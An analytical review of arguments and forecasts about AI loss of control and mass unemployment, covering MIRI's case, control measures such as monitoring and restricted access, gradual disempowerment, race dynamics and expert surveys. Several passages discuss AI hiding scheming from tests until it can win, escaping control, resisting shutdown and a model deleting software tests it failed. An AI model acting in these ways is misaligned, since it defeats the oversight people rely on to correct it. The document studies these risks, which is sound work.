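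Some mathematical models support the coffee example. They suggest that most ways a sufficiently capable goal-directed system could generalise from training lead to seeking power or undermining control. The 2025 edition identifies a serious weakness in some of these models, which assume that every way of generalising is equally likely. This is like predicting what a trained typist will produce from the fact that most random strings of letters are gibberish. The models also rely on the concept of an AI's "goals", which researchers cannot yet observe directly in general-purpose systems.

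The size of the incentive also depends on the goal. An AI that has to summarise a document by noon gains almost nothing from acquiring a data centre, and would probably miss its deadline if it tried. Developers could also train systems to accept shutdown, but that solution is only as reliable as the training. Resistance to shutdown is a plausible default for a system with ambitious, long-lasting and mistaken goals, but much less plausible for one given a series of small jobs.

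### Whether it could succeed

MIRI imagines superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, and so would do almost 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI expects them to win a conflict with humans for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the 11th century.

However, inventing takes experiments as well as thinking. If a weapon takes a year to develop, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments, thinking 10,000 times faster still leaves six months of waiting. MIRI acknowledges this bottleneck but expects a superintelligence to need fewer tests, much as designers of space probes rely on careful planning and simulation. That would shorten the delay by an unknown amount.

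Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They would let capability grow but try to prevent it from turning into power. Their methods include audits, continuous monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access its task requires. Simpler, more reliable AI could also supervise more capable AI. They consider human approval of every decision a poor method, because it either destroys the benefits of automation or leads the person to approve decisions without scrutiny.

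MIRI replies that companies build AI because they want it to have large effects, so they will give it the access it needs. A superintelligence that nobody connects to anything would be safe but useless. This trade-off is real, although an AI could do useful work such as accounting without access to a power station. Restrictions would probably work against a system slightly more capable than its supervisors, but nobody knows how well they would work against a vastly more capable one.

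Escaping control is also easier than destroying humanity. The 2025 edition notes that computer viruses have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet. An AI system could likewise be impossible to recall and still do limited damage. The evidence for MIRI's last premise supports an escape more strongly than it supports the extinction that MIRI expects to follow.

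### How automated AI research shortens the time to correct faults

The five premises do not include a timescale, but automated AI research could make the process much faster. Suppose developers produce a new generation of AI every year, and researchers need six months to discover that one has a harmful tendency. They then have time to fix it before the next generation. If AI takes over enough of the research for a new generation to arrive every two months, three more will exist by the time anyone finds the fault. The faulty system will have helped to design them, and each will be more capable than the last. Each generation may also speed up work on the next, which would keep shortening the gaps.

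The same tools could help researchers find faults faster. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) allows for this but warns that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. Researchers can check whether a program runs, but they have no comparable way to check that a system will remain honest in a situation nobody has tested. Laws, institutions and worker retraining may not speed up either, so faster AI research could cause unemployment as well as loss of control.

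The main objection is that research also requires experiments, which run on scarce chips. If half of the time goes into waiting for them, even instant thinking would only double the pace of research. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected AI research to be automated gradually, with no sudden moment at which AI starts to improve itself. But doubling the pace would still halve the time available for corrections if safety work did not speed up.

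### How competition rewards early release

Competition gives developers a reason to accept risks that they would all prefer to avoid. Imagine two equal companies that can either wait for safety work or rush. Winning is worth 100 to a company, and a disaster costs each of them 100. The chance of disaster is 2% if both wait, 10% if one rushes and 20% if both do. A company that rushes against a patient rival wins 90% of the time if there is no disaster. These are a company's average results:

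| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 47 | −1 |
| Company rushes | 71 | 20 |

Each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. So both rush and get 20 each, when they could have had 47 each if both had waited. But if each company lost 1,000 in a disaster instead of 100, waiting would be better whatever the rival did.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high. Secrecy about what each firm's AI can do makes it harder for them to slow down together. In a different model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the industry among more firms moves resources towards speed.

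A company that fully believed MIRI's argument would have no reason to race, since the winner would die too. Racing depends on people who doubt the argument or think losing to someone worse is the greater danger. States may reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. One cautious company or country could not stop the rest. The paper cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them controlled by people who dismissed safety concerns.

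Narayanan and Kapoor call arms races an old problem with familiar solutions. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies neglected safety because other people bore the costs, until regulation made the companies pay. Safety even helped self-driving car companies to compete. Waymo, which had a strong safety record, pulled ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

These examples give reason for optimism about accidents that people can see, trace to a company and survive. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that regulation worked less well for social media, where it is hard to prove which product caused which harm. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, and a race between states could easily involve it. A regulator can revoke a licence after a crash, but that penalty comes too late if the first serious accident does permanent harm.

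### The case that AI will remain a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor count even major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal", because these changed society over decades while people and institutions kept control. They present a similar course for AI as the middle of the range of outcomes they expect, and do not claim to know what will happen once AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025.

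They mainly argue that new AI methods, useful products and widespread adoption arrive at different speeds. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign buildings, jobs and training to benefit from it. AI has similar delays. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn from crashes that quickly.

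Slow adoption would also filter out bad systems. If a robot broke traffic laws because someone asked it to fetch paperclips quickly, people would stop using it long before they put it in charge of a factory. This is a good reply to stories about AI that takes instructions too literally, but it is less convincing against a system that behaves well until it has power, since that system would pass the earlier tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to look for deception, and that well-defended infrastructure would limit the harm if they missed it. MIRI doubts that inspection will be good enough, and quotes researchers in the field who say they do not understand how these systems work.

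Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could help determine whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers once gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. The comparison doesn't justify ignoring the risk, since the sensible response to a 2% chance of impact was to keep measuring the asteroid's path.

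They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI, which would keep people both employed and in control. Employers would pay for this work because badly supervised AI makes expensive mistakes. But supervision costs money, and employers will want less of it as AI appears more reliable. Korinek and Suh's objection about new jobs also applies, because a sufficiently general AI could do the supervising too.

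In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, STABL, and classified responses to AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to that transformation. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe. Others focus on the obstacles and try to protect existing professions and institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues want more work from people who take both seriously.

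Kapoor and colleagues discuss the example of someone claiming that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. They agree with sceptics that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers, but want to ask next whether trials could safely become faster. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They want alignment to be only one of many defences and consider resilience, society's ability to limit and recover from harm, the most neglected of them.

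Kapoor and colleagues also take self-improving AI seriously enough to test for it. AI has improved rapidly on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their first evaluations, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. This is decent evidence that those agents could not yet do open-ended AI research alone. It doesn't show how much they speed up human researchers, and much of AI development consists of programming and experiments with results that are easy to score. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluations as models improve, which is wise because such results quickly go out of date.

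Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a claim about direction with claims about speed and scale. Kapoor and colleagues accept much of the claim about direction but dispute how fast society will change. Their argument is stronger against sudden mass unemployment than against loss of control, because loss of control does not depend on wide adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute most of the risk to deployment rather than development. However, a company that lets AI do its research, as the fictional OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, has already deployed it.

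The obstacles that slow AI adoption would still matter after a system escaped human control. A rogue system would need electricity, chips and, for a while, people to maintain them. It would also have less authority to exploit if institutions had been slow to delegate decisions to AI. Slow adoption may therefore do more to limit the damage from an escape than to prevent one.

### What researchers can test now

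Researchers can already compare AI with experts field by field, although open-ended work is harder to judge. They can test whether an agent persists when it meets obstacles and whether it pursues the same aim across unrelated tasks. They can also measure how much AI speeds up research, if companies give them access.

Researchers can only partly test whether training instils the right goals, because they observe behaviour and have to infer the goals from it. Experiments can show whether a system resists shutdown, but not what it would do if it were capable enough to prevent it. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would succeed in escaping human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tracking the abilities a system would need before it could escape. It describes the current findings as evidence about those separate abilities,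 not as evidence that current systems could cause full loss of control.

The deepest disagreement is about whether lessons from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. One defender of MIRI's position in the thread compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. Whether it grows up in a day or a decade, and however much its keepers learn while it is small, they have to be right the first time it is strong enough to burn the city down. A critic answered that a difference between two situations isn't enough to show that the lessons will fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. On this view, MIRI has to explain why the difference between weaker and stronger AI matters.

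The critic accepted one such explanation, that a system already working against its developers may hide this until it can win, so tests meant to detect the problem would miss it. But the critic saw no reason why the ability to scheme should appear only with the ability to take over the world. If it appears earlier, developers could study scheming in systems too weak to do much harm. The defender was not persuaded, because developers had not even stopped a current model from deleting software tests that it failed.

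Tests for scheming can provide stronger evidence for part of MIRI's argument than against it, because a system may hide its scheming. Researchers who catch a weak system scheming have good evidence for that part of the argument and a chance to work on a remedy. If they find nothing, the system may be harmless or may have recognised the test, and such a result becomes less reassuring as AI gets better at distinguishing tests from real use.

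## Whether mass joblessness makes loss of control more likely

Some writers think people could lose control even to AI that isn't scheming against its developers, because governments and companies would gradually stop needing people. On this view, mass joblessness is one cause of loss of control.

Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, still treated mass joblessness and loss of control separately. They discussed how automation could concentrate power, and covered losing control of the future to AI under its own heading. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) connected the two in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and much of the later work on the subject builds on or disputes that paper.

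### Why it matters that governments need workers

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work to function. A government needs taxes from people with incomes, officials to carry out its policies and soldiers who will obey. A company needs staff, who could leave. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

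A general strike today stops the trains, closes the ports and cuts tax receipts, so the government has to negotiate. If machines ran the trains and ports, and their owners paid most of the tax, the strikers would not be withholding anything the government needed. The government would then have one less reason to listen to them, though it might still do so because of elections, the law or decency.

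AI could also follow harmful incentives more efficiently than people do. If a company profits from gambling addicts, some of its employees will object, leak documents or resign, but an AI system running its marketing probably wouldn't.

Losses in one area make losses in the others worse. People without wages have less money to give to political campaigns and matter less as customers. Governments that depend on AI companies write rules that suit those companies. AI produces more of what people read and watch, which could make it seem normal to hand still more decisions to AI.

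A basic income would replace lost wages without restoring workers' bargaining power. Recipients would depend on the state just when it has less reason to care about them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see redistribution as shifting the burden from the economy to the state, which is probably their most important point about unemployment. The wage collapse in some economic models would weaken workers in much the same way, even if everyone kept a job.

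Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. It would be relative if people's share of all income fell from 100% to 10% while the economy grew twentyfold, because they would be twice as rich but have a tenth of their former share of economic power. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer secure food or land. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path to absolute disempowerment in which AI spreads, people lose viable jobs, and they cannot afford to survive.

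*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) counts something as loss of control only if people lose meaningful influence over civilisation with no realistic means of getting it back. Poverty and dependence alone do not meet this standard, so a country with 40% unemployment and working elections would be in terrible trouble but would not have lost control.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument about incentives. They think powerful organisations care about ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those organisations' hold on power through elections or revolt. A state that earns its money from its citizens' work has a reason to build schools, because educated workers pay more tax. If AI does the work, the state loses that financial reason.

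The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies. Their governments can earn money from these resources without investing in their citizens' education. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries.

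But oil states vary widely. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received just over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 but was still 109 in 2010.

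*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overlooks this variation. It names Oman, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela as resource-rich states and claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record. It recommends that governments pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so. That seems sensible, but a government that depends on AI taxes has the kind of income that is supposed to make it neglect its citizens, so the law would also have to protect their claim to the money.

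Norway, whose oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, is the best-known exception to the resource curse. Drago and Laine attribute this to the strong democracy and competent civil service that Norway already had when it found oil. They also cite research finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states that were already fairly democratic did not. If the analogy with AI holds, a country's institutions before mass unemployment may matter more than the unemployment itself.

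According to Eibl and Hertog, credible threats of revolt push autocrats to build welfare states, as happened in Oman. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work again, because AI surveillance could detect a revolt early and armed drones could defeat it.

Oil states are decent evidence that a government can neglect people it doesn't need. But people still run all of these states, so they are poor evidence that AI would end up in charge. Drago and Laine expect humans to control the powerful organisations for at least a while. The intelligence curse is therefore mainly a route to Aaronson and Barak's AI-Dystopia, in which a small elite has the power. It could still make loss of control more likely if that elite later handed its decisions to AI.

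### How companies might hand over decisions

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe such a handover, which they call "erosion of control". Companies first let AI write emails and do administrative work, then let it run departments and supply chains. A company that insists on human managers is slower than its rivals and has to give in. Eventually business moves too fast for people to follow, so managing it takes even more AI. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and turning the systems off would destroy their livelihoods. Armies face the same pressure, since a force without AI would lose to one that had it.

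Joblessness plays a smaller part here than in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A company could keep all its staff and still let AI make every decision, or lay off most of them while a few executives kept control. Whether people keep control depends on whose work AI replaces. Replacing analysts would mostly cause unemployment, but replacing executives would transfer control of the company. Drago and Laine imagine AI working its way up a company, beginning with a freeze on hiring juniors and ending, in a few firms, with the board replacing the chief executive with AI. They call the final stage their most speculative.

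Layoffs can still make the transfer harder to reverse. Suppose a delivery company dismisses its dispatchers and lets AI plan the routes. It could rehire them in the first month if something went wrong, but five years later they have retired or forgotten the work, and the network may have grown too complicated for people to run.

Mass joblessness might also help a hostile AI seize power. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its authors said that much of their interest in the subject came from a belief that disempowerment, like races between developers, makes an AI takeover more likely. People with little money or influence would presumably find it harder to slow those races or resist a takeover. The same author admitted that the paper hardly develops this link, although it is the part of the argument that bears most directly on loss of control in the narrow sense.

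### Votes, property and aligned AI

The simplest objection is that people without jobs can still vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) uses it to defend a proposal for "A-corps", special companies for AI agents that could accumulate resources. The paper responds to the fear of disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and can redistribute the proceeds to those who lose their jobs. Pensioners already have political power without working, although they live alongside workers whom the state does need.

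Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, replies that elections could continue while the real decisions were made elsewhere. Politicians would approve AI recommendations that neither they nor the voters understood, and governments would lose the staff who could question those recommendations. In his simulation, the loss of people's ability to govern becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards. These dates are based on relationships he assumed, not on data from real governments, so they shouldn't be treated as forecasts. The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on governments delegating too much to AI, which they could do even at full employment.

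In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that even if nobody earns a wage, somebody owns the machines, and AI could invest the income on the owners' behalf. If AI systems earn nothing, all income still goes to people. If they do earn wages, those wages could fall to the cost of running them, because more of them are easy to make, and governments could tax anything above that. Because most people own little, Davidson expects extreme inequality, but he doesn't see why all humans would lose power.

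Kulveit replied in the comments that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson answered that this is already true. Both are right, but people would have more to lose under mass joblessness. A worker whose savings disappear can still earn a living, while someone who lives entirely on investments or benefits would have no income if those disappeared.

Davidson's most serious objection is that if AI does what its owners want, the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states would have truthful and highly capable AI to advise them. They would learn from it that they were about to lose power, and would have every reason to prevent that. He guesses that if developers solve alignment, universal disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

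Kulveit questions whether such people are really in charge. He expects AI in a government ministry to serve the ministry rather than the minister. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has no real say in how the government spends it. Another commenter pointed out that British kings did not lose their power gradually and unnoticed. Charles I was executed after trying to rule against Parliament, and James II was deposed. The commenter is probably right that this history looks more like a takeover than gradual disempowerment.

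A critic in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for a concrete story in which neither shareholders nor dictators end up with the power. The critic argued that if people were starving while companies built golden statues to AI, politicians could surely win votes by promising to stop it. An author replied that they expected the safeguard most likely to fail first to be AI's lack of strong legal rights. If AI systems could own property, people's share of wealth could shrink without anyone stealing it. A-corps could be a step in that direction, depending on who owned them.

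Davidson tried to write the missing story himself. In his version, hundreds of companies sell AI that flatters its users and plays down distant dangers, because customers prefer it. Without seeking power, the AI uses more and more resources for things people don't value, and culture changes to excuse this. He found the story coherent and more convincing than he expected, but still unlikely, because it requires AI to stay somewhat misaligned for years while millions of AI researchers could be working on the problem.

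He also thinks that people could deal with a gradual problem as it appeared, whereas a sudden takeover would leave them no time to respond. The philosopher Jedlička (2026) makes a similar objection in *Why do we need social singularity*. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues model only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protest, organised opposition and conflict, so in their account society slides towards catastrophe with little resistance. People might even react before AI had taken their jobs, just as savers who expect a bank to fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money.

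Mass unemployment is the kind of event that would provoke a political reaction. Voters might elect a government that restricted AI, which would make loss of control less likely. But a government facing riots might also hurry to deploy AI police, or accept more risk in the hope of faster growth. Jedlička expects that trajectories could branch or reverse, but doesn't predict which way they would go. That caution seems right, since nobody knows whether joblessness would make loss of control more or less likely overall.

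### If people lose control before they lose their jobs

Loss of control could also come before mass joblessness. Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, argued in the 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the date that matters most is the "point of no return", after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome. He thought this point could come years before or years after AI speeds up economic growth. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that it would probably come before.

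*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how control could be lost through automated AI research, as well as gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if experiments and other delays limited the speed-up to a factor of ten, a decade of progress would take a year. They consider loss of control highly likely if developers let such a process run at full speed.

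As in *AI 2027*, research inside one company would then advance faster than the wider economy could adopt it, and most people might still have jobs when the developers lost control. Strict job protection could even widen the gap between research and adoption if it kept AI out of ordinary workplaces but not out of AI research.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says he thinks other disasters could come earlier and faster, but that gradual disempowerment would remain a major problem if humanity survived them. So evidence for a fast route to loss of control makes the slow route less likely to have time to finish, but doesn't refute it. In the British government's Take-Off scenario, both risks develop at once.

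### Unemployment as a warning sign

If mass joblessness came several years before loss of control, it could serve as a warning that AI was replacing people on a large scale, while they still had time to protect elections, property and their ability to run essential services themselves. But the unemployment rate would be a rather crude signal, because it also rises in ordinary recessions.

Some alternative measures are closer to the mechanism. Drago and Laine would watch where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would see a rise in AI's share of revenue towards the oil figures as a sign that the curse was taking hold. But Norway relies on oil without neglecting its citizens, so the measure detects dependence on a resource rather than neglect.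 Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and the proportion of major company decisions in which AI plays a significant part. Data on company decisions would be harder to collect but much more relevant to control.

These figures would give little warning if loss of control came first. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 measures of whether AI is causing explosive growth, and has found no decisive evidence of it. The lab chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative early indicators. That is a good choice for studying growth, but these measures could look normal while a dangerous system was already running inside one company.

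High unemployment caused by AI would therefore be a good reason to worry about control, but low unemployment would offer very little reassurance. People who want early warning of the fast route need to know what is happening inside AI companies, especially how quickly AI is speeding up its own development.

### An invented example of the two risks over 20 years

To see how the two risks interact, suppose mass unemployment has a hazard of 5% a year, meaning the rate at which it begins if it hasn't already, and loss of control has a hazard of 2% a year. These numbers are invented. Both hazards stay constant for 20 years, and for now neither event affects the other's hazard.

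Call the two hazards u = 0.05 and c = 0.02, and the number of years T = 20. The chances are:

- Neither happens: e^(−(u + c)T) = e^(−1.4) = 25%.
- Unemployment comes first: u/(u + c) × (1 − e^(−(u + c)T)) = 5/7 × 75.3% = 54%.
- Loss of control comes first: c/(u + c) × (1 − e^(−(u + c)T)) = 2/7 × 75.3% = 22%.

The chance that at least one of them happens is 75.3%, and the formulas divide that chance in proportion to the hazards. The three results add up to 101% only because of rounding.

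Now suppose better safety research halves the hazard of losing control, to 1% a year. The chance that unemployment comes first rises from 54% to 58%, but only because loss of control is less likely to come before it. Someone who saw only the two forecasts might conclude that the outlook for jobs had got worse, even though jobs were no less secure.

The overall chance of losing control is 1 − e^(−cT), or 33% with the original numbers. This is the sum of the 22% chance that it happens before mass unemployment and an 11% chance that it happens after.

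If mass unemployment changes the later hazard of losing control from c to d, the overall chance becomes:

1 − e^(−(u + c)T) − u × (e^(−dT) − e^(−(u + c)T)) / (u + c − d)

The formula calculates the chance of losing control within 20 years by subtracting from 100% the chance that neither event happens and the chance that unemployment happens but people still keep control. If unemployment doubles the later hazard to 4%, the overall chance of losing control rises from 33% to 42%. If unemployment instead provokes a backlash that halves the later hazard to 1%, the chance falls to 28%.

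| Invented case | Unemployment first | Loss of control first | Neither | Loss of control at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards of 5% and 2% | 54% | 22% | 25% | 33% |
| Hazard of losing control halved throughout | 58% | 12% | 30% | 18% |
| Unemployment doubles the later hazard | 54% | 22% | 25% | 42% |
| Unemployment halves the later hazard | 54% | 22% | 25% | 28% |

The chances of each event coming first are the same in the last two cases, but the chances of losing control are very different. Knowing which event is likely to come first is therefore not enough to tell whether preventing mass unemployment would make AI safer. In the doubling case, eliminating mass unemployment would reduce the chance of losing control from 42% to 33%. In the backlash case, it would raise that chance from 28% to 33%, because voters would never get the shock that made them act.

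Extinction from loss of control would rule out later mass unemployment, but mass unemployment would leave loss of control possible. If every loss of control meant extinction, the chance of ever seeing mass unemployment would be 54%. If people survived loss of control and the labour market carried on as before, the chance would be 1 − e^(−uT), or 63%.

The least realistic assumption is that the hazards stay constant. More capable AI would probably increase both, so loss of control would follow mass unemployment more often than it would by chance, even if joblessness did nothing to cause it. Unemployment would then be a warning sign, and a government that guaranteed everyone a job would spare people a great deal of hardship without changing the risk of losing control.

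## What economists, forecasters and AI researchers predict

Forecasts exist for both mass unemployment and loss of control over superintelligence, but economists have mostly forecast employment and AI researchers have mostly forecast the risk of catastrophe, so the two groups have rarely answered the same questions.

The most detailed employment forecasts come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" (people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants about eight hours.

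### Three versions of AI in 2030

Participants divided their probability among three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including everything that freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers do, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, so the rapid scenario is closer to Hendrycks and colleagues' "Replacement AI" than to their AGI.

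On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%. Participants were predicting which description a panel of experts would choose as the closest match, so the chance that everything in the rapid description comes true is presumably lower than 14%.

### Fewer people working, but little more unemployment

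These are the median economist's forecasts for the United States in 2050:

| Measure | Overall forecast | After slow progress | After rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation rate | 58.3% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Labour share of income | 50% | 52% | 45% |
| Median household income | $93,175 | $91,864 | $100,000 |

Labor force participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025 and unemployment was about 4%, so about 60% of adults had a job. If participation were 55% and unemployment 6%, 52% would have one. About one adult in twelve would have gone from working to not working, but the unemployment rate would rise by only about two percentage points because most of them would have stopped looking for work.

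Karger and colleagues attribute the loss of 10 million jobs to AI by comparing two scenarios. Labor force participation, which was 62% in early 2026, would fall by 7 percentage points if AI progress were rapid and by 2.8 points if it were slow. The difference of 4.2 points is 60% of the fall under rapid progress, although they call it "roughly half" in the abstract. In an adult population of 270 million, 4.2 points is about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million.

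This is probably an underestimate. The population will grow, as Karger and colleagues point out. The slow scenario also describes AI only in 2030, leaving it another 20 years to improve by 2050. The Congressional Budget Office expects participation of about 62% in 2050, three points above the economists' forecast for slow progress, and some of that gap could also be due to AI.

The economists were very unsure about the rapid scenario. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the results from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives their 80% intervals as 45.5% to 61% for workforce participation in 2050 and 1% to 7% for annual economic growth, with a median growth forecast of 3.5%. Each end of these intervals is the median of the limits that individual economists gave. Karger and colleagues also pooled the forecasts into a single distribution, which includes the disagreement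 between economists. In this distribution, there is about a 14% chance that participation is below 45%, which would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

Even so, the survey's central forecasts are milder than some others. Its AI specialists expected unemployment of 8% by 2050 after rapid progress. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years, and the Millennium Project's panel had expected 24% worldwide by 2050. The specialists also expected economic growth of 5.3% a year, well below the 18% in Korinek and Suh's model of full automation.

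The economists' main reason was that new technology spreads slowly. Many cited electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

Some of their answers are still hard to reconcile with the scenario. In the rapid case, they expect skilled trades and industrial work to shrink from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, and care and service work to grow to 57%. But they expect business and analytical jobs to stay at about 20%. It seems odd that office work would keep its share for 20 years after AI had surpassed every paralegal and clerical worker. The superforecasters expect that share to fall to 16%.

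The sample has weaknesses too. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts the team contacted completed the survey. The 69 economists tended to be younger and less cited than those invited. Only 35% were from North America, and just two came from the list of well-known names such as Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers by experience and region, which changed the results little. But reweighting cannot correct for opinions that make people more or less likely to spend eight hours on a survey about AI.

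### Disagreement about what capable AI would do

Karger and colleagues found that, in long-run forecasts, experts disagreed more about the effects of highly capable AI than about whether it would arrive. They were testing Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI and jobs mainly because they disagree about how good AI will get. They fitted a probability distribution to each participant's answers and estimated how much of the variation came from each source.

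A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose two economists both expect participation of 55% after rapid progress and 59% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 7% chance and the other 20%, roughly the range covered by the middle half of the economists. Their overall forecasts are 58.7% and 58.2%, half a point apart. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 14% chance and still expect 59% otherwise, but one expects participation of 48% after rapid progress and the other expects 60%. Their overall forecasts are 57.5% and 59.1%, about three times as far apart.

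The finding depends on everyone having imagined roughly the same rapid scenario. If an economist assumed unreliable robots, a disagreement about AI would look like one about economics. Depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of economists also gave forecasts for the rapid scenario that were inconsistent with their overall forecasts. But the economists' written reasons support the finding, since they were mostly about adoption, demography and past technologies. If the finding is right, news of a more capable model will do little to settle the argument about jobs.

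### Surveys about extinction and catastrophe

The most famous survey of AI researchers is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. One version of the main question was about the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version, and their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. A minority who gave very high numbers raised the mean.

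In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, Grace explains that each respondent was randomly given one of three versions, including one limited to the next hundred years. The medians were 5% or 10%. She rejects the suspicion that the survey mainly attracted worried people, because the invitation did not mention risk and respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This is good evidence against that bias, but it also means that many of the answers came from people with no developed view. Grace calls the results rough estimates.

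The question combines extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of the 5% applies to each. The same researchers' median date for AI outperforming people at all tasks was 2047, and many would presumably choose an earlier date today.

The choice of respondents can matter more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found a mean of 50.5% on a nearly identical question among the audience at a public event at Harvard University, before the event began. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are not a random sample. The organisers had also added a remark about AI developing "unimpeded".

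A newer survey is more useful for comparison with the employment forecasts, because it has similar slow and rapid scenarios. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel answered questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median AI expert gave these probabilities:

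| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

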